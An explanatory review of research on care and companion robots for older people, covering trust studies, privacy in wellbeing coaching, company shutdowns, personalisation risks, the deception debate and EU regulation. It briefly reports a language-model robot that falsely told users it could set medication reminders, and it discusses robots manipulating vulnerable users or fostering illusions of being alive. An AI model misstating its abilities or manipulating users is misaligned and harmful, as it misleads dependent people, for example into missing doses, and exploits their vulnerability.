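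Brian can tell from Robbie's question what is about to happen and can refuse, which is helpful for someone with dementia. But these tasks are all prompts, so someone still has to provide the lunch and notice if he doesn't eat it, and Brenda remains his carer. The couple also depend on a university laboratory for a service that most households could not arrange.

Older people in Begum's focus groups often preferred robots that looked like pets, and some compared Stretch to a coat hanger. Begum now thinks appearance doesn't matter. Aaron Edsinger, who runs the company that makes Stretch, argues that a plain robot has an advantage because a humanoid would raise expectations too high. He has a product to sell, but the disappointment with Misty's lack of conversation supports his point about expectations. One couple's story shows that a robot can become part of a difficult daily routine, but not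 how often this would happen in other homes.

### After the novelty wears off

First impressions can change within days. One man in the Guardian study disliked Misty's large eyes, especially when he was in a low mood and wanted to avoid eye contact, but later grew fond of the robot.

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (Van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) measured trust repeatedly over four weeks. Fourteen people aged 61 to 90 from two retirement villages completed eight sessions with the robot Pepper, which told them about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. An experimenter controlled when the robot continued. Ten participants met both an emotionally expressive version and a neutral one, while the other four met only the neutral one.

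Neither trust nor overall attachment to the robot changed significantly. But the sessions lasted only five to eight minutes, so each person spent about an hour with Pepper in total. The researchers first measured trust after the fourth session, so they could have missed an early rise or fall. Ratings of how easy the robot was to use rose, but mainly at a final meeting without the robot, so practice is not an obvious explanation.

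People who were more attached to Pepper also trusted it more. Average trust was 3.75 out of 5 among the highly attached and 2.75 among those with little attachment, but only two people were highly attached. Four of the 14 participants said they would miss the robot, and two of them had low attachment scores, so even people with low scores may be upset when a robot is taken away.

Zafrani, Nimrod and colleagues (2024), in *Assimilation of socially assistive robots by older adults*, followed 19 Israelis aged 75 to 97 who had an exercise robot called Gymmy at home for six weeks and could use it whenever they liked. Gymmy demonstrated upper-body exercises, corrected the user's movements and set memory games. The researchers interviewed participants before and after the six weeks, phoned them every week and collected the robot's usage records. They then divided the participants into two groups,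 which they called Fans and Skeptics.

| | Fans (9 people) | Skeptics (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 83 | 79 |
| Exercise before the study | mostly basic or none | mostly extensive and varied |
| Earlier knowledge of robots | mostly none | 8 of 10 had some |
| Use of Gymmy | regular throughout | fell after early enthusiasm |
| View of Gymmy at the end | enjoyable and useful | too simple, slow or limited |

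Gymmy gave most Fans something they had been missing, whereas most Skeptics already exercised and soon got bored. More demanding exercises might have kept some Skeptics interested, though several also complained about technical faults. The researchers grouped people by what they said about their experience, which partly explains why the groups' opinions differ.

The Skeptics used the robot less over time because they had little reason to keep using it, not because they trusted robots less. By the end, most had a slightly better opinion of assistive robots in general, and only two of the ten still thought such robots could be dangerous. A company that saw only the usage records could mistake their boredom for distrust and offer reassurance instead of the harder exercises they wanted.

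The Fans may have become too trusting. In the final interviews, all of them said that robots carried no risks. Six weeks of arm exercises cannot justify that belief about a robot that handles medication or lifts people. Even with a familiar robot, a user who stops checking its instructions out of routine may miss a later error that would otherwise have lowered their trust.

### What ElliQ's figures measure

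Commercial companion robots have longer records of use, although much of the data comes from the companies that make them. ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head and stands beside a touch screen. Fortune (2026) reports that some people have used it since a test programme in 2019. The robot starts conversations, suggests activities and gives reminders, using what it has learned about the person's interests, personality and habits.

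*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of ElliQ users in programmes run by health and care organisations. Some of the researchers worked for Intuition Robotics. The survey went to 278 people, and 173 replied. On average, respondents had been registered for more than nine months and had used ElliQ for about seven. Eighty per cent agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, and 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better.

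These results show that some older people keep using a companion robot well after the first few weeks. They are much weaker evidence of how many give up, because the survey included only people with at least 30 days of use, and those who replied had been more active than those who didn't. If none of the people who didn't reply felt less lonely, the 80% would fall to about 50% of everyone approached. ElliQ itself presented the survey, so some people may have been reluctant to criticise the robot.

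The company's best-known figure is harder to interpret. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* advertises a "95% reduction in loneliness" and more than 30 interactions a day, six days a week. According to Broadbent and colleagues, the loneliness figure came from New York's Office for the Aging and covered 107 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days. It could mean that 95% of them felt less lonely or that their loneliness fell by 95%, a far larger effect. Neither the survey nor this figure came with a comparison group.

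Studies with comparison groups give some evidence that companion robots reduce loneliness and depression in older people. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received a care robot. Loneliness and depression improved significantly more in the robot group. In a study of another companion robot, Hyodol, the reductions were not statistically significant.

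None of this shows that people trust ElliQ. Broadbent and colleagues write that trust can be classified by how often, how consistently, in how many ways and how deeply someone interacts with the robot. These are measures of use. A company that treats use as trust has a reason to count it as a success whenever something keeps people talking.

Fortune (2023) describes a New York widow who fell in her television room. Her companion robot, ElliQ, heard her call and rang her neighbour, then her daughter. This gave her good reason to trust it more, but only to get help after similar falls. ElliQ cannot move around the home, so someone who falls where it can't hear them would need another way to call for help.

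People also differ on whether they like ElliQ speaking first. Its prompts, which come several times a day, surprised or annoyed some users, and Broadbent and colleagues consider it most suitable for people who live alone and don't see themselves as socially active. Gymmy, by contrast, waited for its user to press a button, and one man wished it had called him by name and told him it was time to practise. The right amount of prompting varies so much that users should probably be able to set it themselves.

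ElliQ may also be difficult to predict. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* notes that outsiders cannot tell how it learns, because the software is proprietary. The company updates it every three to four weeks, or about eight to ten times in seven months. If it begins to speak more often, the user cannot easily tell whether it has learned something about her or the company has changed the software.

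### One robot, several people to satisfy

Most older people in the Guardian study were comfortable with the robot, largely because they trusted the carers who helped set it up. Few worried about privacy, and some said they had "nothing to hide". The carers themselves and the older people's relatives were more cautious, especially about the camera, the microphone and who could see the data.

Carers also have privacy to protect. One care worker described families who had installed webcams to watch over a relative: "This means they can also see what I'm doing". Such webcams may reassure the family but embarrass the older person.

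Professionals can disagree too. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, describe a study of views on a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff worried about the person's dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming. Caregivers considered observation necessary to their duties, even if it infringed on dignity and autonomy. The developers responded with software that analyses joint movement without storing camera images. This prevents anyone from looking at the images later, but it doesn't settle whether the older person can switch the monitoring off.

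Older people valued being able to mute the whole Guardian system, but muting it could also silence a medication reminder. Relatives who rely on the reminders would need to know when they were off, and the robot could tell them without letting them unmute it. Carers also had to decide how much to rely on the app, since an older person can tap "done" without having taken the tablet. Some care workers were glad that they no longer had to phone every day, while others said they still had to check whether people had followed the reminders.

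In Britain, a research network called Emergence asked people what they would want from a robot before one was built for them. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (Higgins, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven workshops held in 2022 with older people, carers and health professionals. Total attendance was 61, counting some people more than once. The older participants first discussed fictional characters with different degrees of frailty, which made it easier to raise embarrassing problems. They then responded to drawings of imaginary robots. One robot helped people climb stairs, another suggested activities when it detected low mood, and a third helped with using the toilet.

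Participants wanted every robot to adapt to its user's needs. They accepted monitoring if it suited the person's health, and thought the right amount might change as a condition progressed or after an event such as a fall. They also wanted a robot to do more on bad days, but Higgins and colleagues warn that relying on it too much could make someone frailer. A robot should confirm that its user had taken a medicine, not just remind them to take it. If it broke down halfway up the stairs, it should call for help.

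The resulting requirements are that the main user should be in control and that carers should find the robot easy to use. These goals can conflict after a fall, when a relative wants more monitoring and the older person may be too unwell to discuss it. One solution would be for the older person to decide in advance what extra monitoring she would accept, who could turn it on and when it would end. She could then predict what the robot would do, even if someone else turned on the extra monitoring.

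In *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging*, Potter, Hawley and colleagues (2026) describe the concerns of 20 older people and a smaller number of relatives, friends and carers. One participant asked, "Can you tell it to stop?" Others wanted to know who would decide how much exercise a robot recommended, who would set it up and who would repair it. They feared having to clean, charge and maintain the machine when, as one said, "we want the robot to look after us!" They also feared surveillance and the loss of human care.

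The two papers seem to draw largely on the same workshops, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The older participants were well enough to attend sessions of up to four hours, and people with severe frailty or dementia did not take part directly. Their needs were represented mainly through the fictional characters and the views of carers and professionals. The workshops could therefore only partly represent the wishes of people like Brian Marquis, who has dementia and lives with a robot.

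### When the company closes

A robot that has worked well for years can still stop working if its maker runs out of money. In December 2024, Embodied, which made the children's companion robot Moxie, announced that it was closing. Gizmodo's *Moxie’s $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die* reports that an expected round of funding had fallen through at the last minute. Moxie needed a constant connection to servers that the company could no longer afford to run.

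The servers supported almost everything that made Moxie a companion. According to HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss*, they ran the language models that produced its speech and a filter that kept conversations suitable for children. Embodied said the shutdown would probably come within days but gave no exact date. DeGeurin (2024) points out in *‘I love you… goodbye’* that people who buy such products still depend on the company for the software.

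*Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026) analyses Embodied's public messages and families' online reactions. It finds that the company had no structured way to end the relationship it had encouraged, so parents had to deal with the technical problems and explain the loss to their children. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines who should be responsible for the distress such a closure causes.

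Moxie's users were children, but older people can also lose a companion robot when it shuts down. The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) describes Jibo, a home robot that resembled ElliQ and had a small, devoted following before it shut down. An older person may also lose practical help, because the same robot may remind her to take her medication and call her daughter if she falls. The widow whom ElliQ helped after her fall wondered whether she "could have made it" through months of grief without the robot.

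People can judge from experience how good a robot's reminders are, but not whether its maker is about to go bankrupt. A user might therefore have calibrated trust in what the robot does today but wrongly assume that it will still be there next month. Research projects create a similar risk. Some Guardian participants were unhappy when the researchers took the robot away, and Robbie's future depends partly on a university pilot.

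Researchers have tried some ways to make parting with a robot less upsetting. Van Maris and colleagues gave each participant a photograph with Pepper and contact details in case they wanted to see it again. Pataranutaporn (2026) proposes that AI companions have a planned lifespan that users know about from the start. That might make the loss easier to accept, but someone who depends on a robot for her medicines would also need a replacement before it stopped working.

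For practical tasks, the provider could give several months' notice, store the reminder schedule on the robot so that reminders still work without the servers, and offer a copy that a carer or another robot could use. The copy should include what the robot has learned, such as how long after dinner its owner takes her pill. Otherwise the next robot would have to learn her routine from scratch, and might remind her at the wrong time until it had.

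## A wellbeing coach that collects personal data

A robot that has learned when its owner finishes dinner can remind her to take her pill at the right moment. A relative or an insurer could also learn a good deal about her health from the data the robot keeps. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) tested what makes people trust a robot with such information.

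The researchers showed four short videos to 200 adults, mostly from Britain and the United States, with an average age of 44. In each video, a client meets a human coach, who is assisted by a robot that appears as an animated character on a screen. The robot has analysed data from the client's fitness tracker and calendar. It tells the coach that the client was probably cycling or jogging early last Friday, and that a raised heart rate during a "date night" might indicate "an intimate activity". The researchers chose a sensitive example so that viewers would take the privacy risk seriously.

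The client had already agreed to let the robot use the tracker. The videos differed in three other ways: whether the robot told the client beforehand what it had inferred (transparency), whether it asked which items it could share (user control), and whether it volunteered its findings or waited for the coach to ask (proactivity). After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot and how appropriately it had handled privacy.

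| Explained its inferences | Asked permission | Volunteered findings | Trust | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 3.96 | 2.77 |
| Yes | No | No | 4.10 | 2.94 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.46 | 4.17 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.81 | 4.75 |

The robots that asked permission scored an average of 0.6 points higher for trust and 1.6 points higher for privacy. But the client in the videos always answered "All", so the coach still got all the data. A company could presumably raise trust by asking for permission that few people refuse.

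People also trusted the robot more when it asked permission without giving an explanation than when it gave an explanation without asking permission. Some of that extra trust was probably misplaced, because a client who has heard only that the robot holds heart-rate data and calendar entries can hardly guess what it will reveal.

### Three factors in four videos

Three factors with two settings each make eight combinations, and Nilgar and colleagues used four of them to keep the study manageable. If +1 means that a feature is present and −1 that it is absent, the four videos all satisfy this equation:

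user control = transparency × proactivity

In the first video, for example, −1 = (−1) × (+1). The two videos in which the robot asked permission were therefore the one where it was both transparent and proactive and the one where it was neither. The advantage of asking permission could come from the asking itself, from this combination of the other two factors, or from both. Viewers might particularly dislike a robot that volunteers findings it never mentioned to the client, as the robot in the first video did, and this would lower the average for the videos without permission. Transparency and proactivity have the same problem, since each factor equals the product of the other two.

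Permission is still the most likely explanation. Participants ranked it as the strongest influence on their answers. The second robot explained its inferences and then waited for the coach to ask. It was more restrained than the first but scored almost as badly.

The claim that transparency matters little has weaker support. Participants trusted the fourth robot significantly more than the third, but it was both more transparent and more proactive, so either difference could be responsible. Showing different participants different sets of four videos, so that the study covered all eight combinations, would have helped to separate the two effects.

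How people rate videos may also differ from how they act at home. Participants watched someone else's private information being revealed in front of a coach they had never met. They might be much angrier if their own date night were mentioned, but might not care if their step count went to a nurse they knew.

Asking permission would also be more of a nuisance in daily life. Half the participants wanted the robot to ask both before and during the session, and nearly all the others wanted it to ask only beforehand. A home robot that asked about every use of data might interrupt its owner several times a day, until she approved everything without listening. Andriella and colleagues describe a "privacy–personalisation paradox", in which people worry about privacy but give up their data for a service that suits them. The participants in the coaching study fit this description fairly well. Their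 concern about online privacy averaged 5.97 out of 7, yet 92 of the 200 often wore activity trackers.

### What a robot collects and infers

Andriella and colleagues write that a robot may draw on four kinds of information to personalise its behaviour: fairly stable facts such as a person's language, behaviour such as smiles and routines, performance on tasks, and direct instructions.

*An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a dementia care system that stores personal details, meaningful activities, emotional triggers and care preferences. At each turn of a conversation, the system adds the picture on display, what the person just said, and an estimate of their mood from face and voice. A language model uses this information to reply in a suitable style, such as supportive or guiding. A list of emotional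 triggers can help a robot avoid upsetting someone, but it would also help anyone who wanted to pressure them.

Inferences can reveal more about a person than the data they are drawn from. A reminder robot has to detect whether its user has taken her tablet. If it also records that she misses more doses each month and repeats her questions, the pattern may indicate that she is developing dementia before a doctor has told her. She may have agreed to the microphone without realising that anyone could learn this from it.

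A robot that moves around a flat by itself can film visitors who never agreed to this, and can approach people and ask them questions. A phone also has a camera and a microphone and goes nearly everywhere with its owner, but she usually decides where to point it. Andriella and colleagues point out that a fixed smart-home device is also easier to anticipate than a robot, because people can learn what it covers. A robot can also reveal personal information during ordinary use, such as when other people in the room hear it give a medication reminder.

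Zhong and Schmiedel found similar concerns when they interviewed people at a nursing home about a robot that would take residents to therapy. Residents were willing to share their hobbies and former jobs with the robot, but relatives did not want it to have information about the family. One care worker thought family and health were unsuitable topics to discuss in a hallway. One resident was satisfied if the robot knocked before entering the room, while another wanted it to wait for permission.

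The resident who wanted the robot to wait was also convinced that anything told to it would stay confidential. Whether that trust is justified depends on where the recordings go and who can open them, and a resident cannot check either by talking to the robot.

Some of this exposure is avoidable. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy*, placed a Misty robot in the homes of eight people with dementia for a week each. A small computer in the home processed and stored all the data. On average, people talked for 17 seconds when answering personal questions and 10 seconds when answering generic ones. They also referred to themselves in 68% of answers to personal questions and 29% of answers to generic ones, which is unsurprising because personal questions asked about things like their former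 work.

The study shows that a robot can hold a personal conversation without sending it to a company. But the researchers had generated all of the robot's speech in advance, and running a capable language model on a small computer at home is harder.

### Five risks of personalisation

In July 2026, Andriella and colleagues published a framework for thinking about the risks of personalised robots. They based it on the research literature and three years of workshops, which included debates among sixteen experts.

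The first risk is a loss of autonomy. A robot that keeps anticipating someone's needs may leave her less able or willing to decide for herself, even if nobody forces her. Andriella and colleagues cite an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without the robotic seal Paro.

The second risk is biased user models. A robot may rely on stereotypes at first, then keep looking for evidence that confirms its initial model of the user. Dehumanisation, which means treating a person as no more than a profile to optimise, can happen even when the model is accurate. Andriella and colleagues acknowledge that the case for this risk is mostly conceptual, with little direct evidence from robots.

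Manipulation means exploiting how people think or feel to serve the system's or its designer's aims instead of the person's considered interests. Persuasion can be acceptable if it is open, serves the person's goals and leaves them free to refuse. In Zhong and Schmiedel's interviews, if a resident was reluctant to attend therapy, every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage them before accepting a refusal. All agreed that the resident should have the final say. A few people would have let the robot mention the resident's progress in therapy, but one care worker warned against misusing health information in this way.

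The fifth risk, privacy violation, includes information that a robot infers or reveals through its behaviour, as well as leaked data. It can continue after the person stops using the robot.

### One robot from design to retirement

Andriella and colleagues illustrate their safeguards with a robot that gives memory training to older people with mild cognitive impairment. They also divide the life of a personalised robot into six stages. An imaginary user of the training robot, a retired bookkeeper, shows how the risks could arise at each stage.

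**Design.** The developers first ask whether the robot needs to personalise anything. In this example it does, because users differ in ability and tire at different rates. The developers let it adjust only the difficulty of exercises, the frequency of reminders and the style of encouragement. If they designed it to maximise the time users spent with it, the design itself would encourage manipulation.

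The robot records the user's scores and completion times. Its microphone will also pick up any phone calls the user makes nearby, so the developers have to make the robot discard data it doesn't need, such as these calls, and tell the user what it keeps.

Suppose a user sleeps badly in his first week and does poorly on the robot's memory exercises, so the robot gives him easy ones. He gets them all right, as it predicted, which strengthens its estimate that he belongs at that level. The robot should sometimes try different exercises to test this estimate, and a therapist should check its model of him. Andriella and colleagues recommend introducing changes gradually and openly to people who can find unexpected ones distressing, such as autistic children. The robot could tell this user that the next exercise will be harder than usual, so that he does not mistake the added difficulty for a sudden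 decline in his memory.

**Interaction.** If the robot gives hints too early, the user may stop trying to remember. He can ask why the robot chose an exercise, pick another or turn the adaptation off. The robot does not tell him it will be sad if he stops.

The robot's records may show that he trains every day and completes everything, but they would look the same if he had come to depend on its hints. Researchers would therefore have to test what he can do without the robot and ask him whether he still feels in charge of his day.

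When he stops using the robot, its provider should help him manage without it and delete or securely retire his data. The provider should not pass his user model on to the next patient, whose abilities may be quite different.

The proposed safeguards can conflict. Andriella and colleagues want users to be able to delete their histories, but they also want logs that show who was responsible if something goes wrong. If the bookkeeper deleted everything after a harmful session, nobody could work out what had happened. The provider could keep a short safety log separately for a fixed period, as long as the bookkeeper knew about it from the start.

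The framework is a sensible checklist, but nobody has shown that users' trust is better calibrated when a robot follows it. The coaching experiment offers some support for user control, but much less for the idea that explanations alone will help.

### The dispute over robots that seem to care

Critics argue that some social robots mislead people just by behaving as designed. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who write about robot ethics, hold that giving a robot the appearance of a mental life is deceptive because it has no thoughts or experiences. The sociologist Sherry Turkle similarly objects that such robots appear to offer companionship but do not understand or care about the user. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) adds that a user's emotional bond with the robot can only be one-sided, which may matter more as the user grows attached to it.

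The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception more narrowly. As *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) explains, they hold that a robot deceives someone only if its design misleads them into believing it is a real person or animal. On this view, a woman who strokes Paro knowing it is a machine is no more deceived than someone who cries at a film. Defenders can add that any calm the robot brings her counts in its favour, even if she is sometimes confused about what it is.

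The disagreement is partly about what the word means, but it also depends on what users believe. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of social robots involving 558 people with dementia and found that people's beliefs often shifted. One person said that a robotic cat had two broken legs and added, "Good job it's not real!" Another recognised a robotic cat as a machine on some days and took it for a real cat on others.

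The first person's remark supports the defenders, since she could feel sorry for the cat while knowing it was a robot. The second case is harder for them, because telling someone once that the cat is a robot may not be enough if she believes something else the next day.

Some false beliefs also caused distress. People became upset when a robotic cat meowed and they could not give it what they thought it wanted. One person screamed and went looking for a robotic dog after staff took it away to clean it and change its battery. These reactions support the critics, but they don't show how common such distress is.

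Thirteen studies described how carers or researchers talked about the robot during sessions. In five, some of them encouraged the illusion that it was alive, for example by suggesting that Paro liked someone. In eight, they took a neutral or truthful approach, and some studies included both.

The evidence of benefits is also limited. Most of the studies reported better mood or less agitation, but only nine measured changes numerically, and few of those changes were statistically significant. It is unclear whether the benefits depended on the illusion. Researchers could test this by introducing the same robot to one group as a machine and to another as a pet, then comparing how calm the two groups were.

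Human carers face the same dilemma. Wang and colleagues mention a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) considers whether a robot should use techniques like this but reaches no clear consensus. A husband can at least judge each day whether the lie is still kind, and he has to answer for it if she finds out.

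A robot can also mislead people who know that it is a machine. *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns* (2024) reports a test in which a robot with a language model repeatedly told users that it could set medication reminders, although it had no such function. A user who believed this and relied on the robot might miss a dose.

Developers have often relied on fairly simple safeguards, such as instructing the language model not to give medical advice. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* found that few studies systematically report how such robots fail or how carers should step in.

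### Language models that remember their users

A language model does not by itself remember earlier conversations, so engineers store notes about the user and add the relevant ones to its instructions. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, built such a memory for Kim, a humanoid robot head. When someone speaks, the software gives each stored memory a score and passes the highest-scoring ones to the language model:

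score = 50 × similarity to what the person said + strength

strength = (3 × newness + 2 × ln(1 + times retrieved) + 1.5 × recent use) × (1 + 0.5 × emotional intensity)

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1. Newness falls from 1 to 0 over the ten days after the software stores the memory, and recent use falls from 1 to 0 over the twenty days after it last retrieved the memory. The number of retrievals never falls.

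Suppose a widower asks a robot with this software what he should do on Sunday. A month ago, he talked about his Sunday walks with his late wife. The software has retrieved this memory ten times, most recently two days ago, and rates its emotional intensity at 1. Its strength is (0 + 4.8 + 1.35) × 1.5, or about 9.2. Yesterday he mentioned, without much emotion, that he would like to try a new café. That memory has a strength of about 4.1, so it needs a similarity score about 0.1 higher to come first. Each retrieval makes the memory of the walks easier to retrieve again. The robot could therefore keep returning to his grief partly because it has done so before, and he would be unable to see why.

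Aschenbrenner and colleagues did not test this kind of long-term use. They collected six preferences from each of 43 people, mostly students, and a week later showed them videos of Kim with and without a memory of those preferences. With the memory, Kim might suggest ordering someone's favourite comfort food instead of pizza. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for "trustworthy" rose from 3.21 to 4.09 and for "warm" from 3.07 to 3.91. Ratings of qualities such as intelligence and rationality hardly changed.

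The higher trust could easily become overtrust, because a robot that remembers someone likes ramen won't necessarily keep their secrets. The researchers conclude that the memory caused no privacy-related discomfort, but they asked only whether Kim seemed creepy, scary, uncanny or weird. Average scores on these questions were about 4.2 both with and without memory. Participants might have answered differently if Kim had brought up an illness instead of their favourite food.

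Memory may also encourage people to reveal more. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 students talk for about five minutes a day, over ten sessions, to an on-screen voice agent with a memory. When students felt that it remembered and understood them, they tended to feel more comfortable discussing personal matters in the next session. But the researchers did not vary the agent's memory. Students who already felt closer to the agent also rated its memory more highly, so their ratings are doubtful evidence of how much it actually remembered.

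*MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026), a study of a voice companion for older adults, describes a similar pattern with the conversational system CareCall. CareCall's long-term memory made it feel more familiar and encouraged people to tell it more, but also raised concerns about privacy and about discussing chronic conditions.

People may become more guarded if a robot repeats what others have told it. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot talked about its past conversations, which were fictional, while working with people on a task. Participants revealed less about themselves to this robot than to one that shared less. The researchers suggest that its stories may have made people wonder where their own words would end up. If so, their caution was sensible, because a woman whose care robot tells her what her neighbour said has good reason to expect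 it to repeat what she says too.

Evidence on dependence comes mainly from studies of chatbots. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 14.8% of participants reported at least one of five symptoms of dependence at the end of the study, although on average participants disagreed that they had them. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that older people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, but that users who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier than other users. Participants answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether dependence caused loneliness or the reverse.

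A robot that remembers its user and starts conversations might encourage more dependence than a chatbot, but finding out would take months of home use. Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026), in *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, followed older people with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis long enough to watch for dependence, but five cases are too few to show how often it occurs.

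## How EU and US rules treat robots that learn after sale

Product safety law mostly assumes that a machine stays the same after sale. The maker assesses the risks, sometimes has an outside body check the result, and puts the product on the market. But a robot that learns from its user may later behave differently from the way it behaved in tests. Requiring a new assessment for every learned change would make such robots impractical, while never requiring one would soon make the original assessment mean very little.

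The EU and US rules are similar. The maker decides before the sale how far the robot may change, much as FEAST's engineers fixed the permitted values for each setting, and must show that the robot is safe within those limits.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, so the older Machinery Directive is still in force as of December 2026. Machines that reach the market under the Directive before the Regulation applies can stay on sale afterwards.

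The regulation covers powered machines with at least one moving part, which includes most robots. However, it excludes household appliances and information technology equipment if EU rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them. A small reminder robot for the home may therefore fall outside it, even if the robot has a moving head. More specific EU laws, such as those on medical devices, take precedence for the risks they cover.

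Suppose a wheeled robot escorts care-home residents to their therapy sessions and learns how fast each likes to go. Its maker allows speeds from 0.3 to 0.9 metres a second. The robot starts everyone at 0.4, and after two months it has learned to escort one woman at 0.7.

Before selling this robot, the maker has to assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour evolves. Besides testing it at 0.4, the maker would have to consider what happens if the robot learns 0.9 for someone who then has a bad week.

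The robot must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", so it could learn a new speed but not a shortcut through the car park. Neither the robot nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while it is learning. This is stricter than setting a single range of speeds. If a speed of 0.8 could make a woman with a walking frame fall, a robot that learned that speed for her would arguably break the rule, even though the maker's range goes up to 0.9.

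The regulation also requires that the robot can be corrected at all times to keep it safe, but does not specify who should be able to correct it. A technician with a laptop might be enough.

The robot must record data about the safety-related decisions its safety software makes, and this data must be kept for a year. A log of safety software versions and interventions must cover five years. These records could show why the robot braked when the woman stumbled. They might not show why the speed had gone from 0.6 to 0.7 the week before, if the maker treats her speed as a preference and not as part of the safety software. The records are kept only so that authorities can check compliance. This rule gives the woman no right to see her own data, though she might be able to get it under data protection law.

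A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, must examine any safety function that relies on machine learning that keeps evolving. A robot that learned how close it could come to people before braking would need this check, but one that learned only a preferred speed, while a fixed limiter enforced the maximum, probably would not. Makers therefore have a good reason to keep learning out of the parts that protect people.

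If the maker planned for a robot to learn something, that learning is not a "substantial modification", a later change that makes someone responsible for a new assessment. A change qualifies only if the maker did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. An increase in speed from 0.4 to 0.7 would not count. If the care home installed software that let the robot travel at 1.5, and this required new sensors and changes to the safety controls, it would count. The care home would then take on the legal duties of a manufacturer.

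### What the robot has to explain

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring predictability in its section on ergonomics. "Where relevant", a machine that evolves must communicate its planned actions comprehensibly to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". The walking robot, for example, might have to announce that it is about to set off at 0.7.

This requirement is useful, but "where relevant" is open to interpretation. The regulation also defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. The care worker who sends the robot out clearly qualifies, but the woman walking beside it may not, in which case the duty to explain would not cover her. Even if it did, the robot could announce its speed every morning without saying that the speed had increased.

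Makers will have little official help in interpreting these rules at first. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the guide to the regulation was still unfinished in April, and existing technical standards only partly covered its AI requirements. Many position papers had called for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions, some of which are in the same section as the rules on learning, but the Commission said it did not expect one.

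### Which parts of the AI Act apply now

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of those standards had appeared by then.

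| Rule | Care robots it affects | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | almost any robot that uses AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to disclose that a system is AI | robots that interact directly with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | robots that count as machinery | 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | for example, robots that infer emotions from faces or voices | 2 December 2027 |
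| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | for example, some medical robots | 2 August 2028 |
| Matching AI requirements for machinery | machinery with high-risk AI | by 2 August 2028 |

The ban covers AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, even if the maker did not intend this. A companion robot would probably break the law if it frightened a woman with dementia into spending her savings on upgrades, but probably not if it coaxed her into chatting for another ten minutes, although that might still be manipulative in the ethical sense.

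Robots must also be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities began enforcing the transparency rules on 2 August. People must be told no later than their first interaction with the robot. This may not help someone with dementia whose beliefs about the robot change from day to day, and it does not cover what the robot has learned since.

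A care home that uses a robot to recognise emotions must also inform the people exposed to it, but a son who uses the same robot privately for his mother does not have to.

### Which care robots are high-risk

AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. Some therapy robots that count as medical devices will meet this test. Software that infers emotions from someone's face or voice is normally high-risk too, even in a companion robot that could not physically hurt anyone. StretchBot's optional emotion scores might qualify when they label someone happy, but the Act's recitals exclude physical states such as fatigue. Inferring mood from a person's words alone does not count either, because it involves no biometric data.

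A simple reminder robot is probably not high-risk, although a missed dose can be dangerous. Under the Digital Omnibus, AI meant only for convenience or user assistance does not perform a safety function. A component can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone, so a maker could not avoid the rules by calling an automatic brake a convenience. But even if a reminder robot met that condition, it usually would not be high-risk because it would not need an outside assessment.

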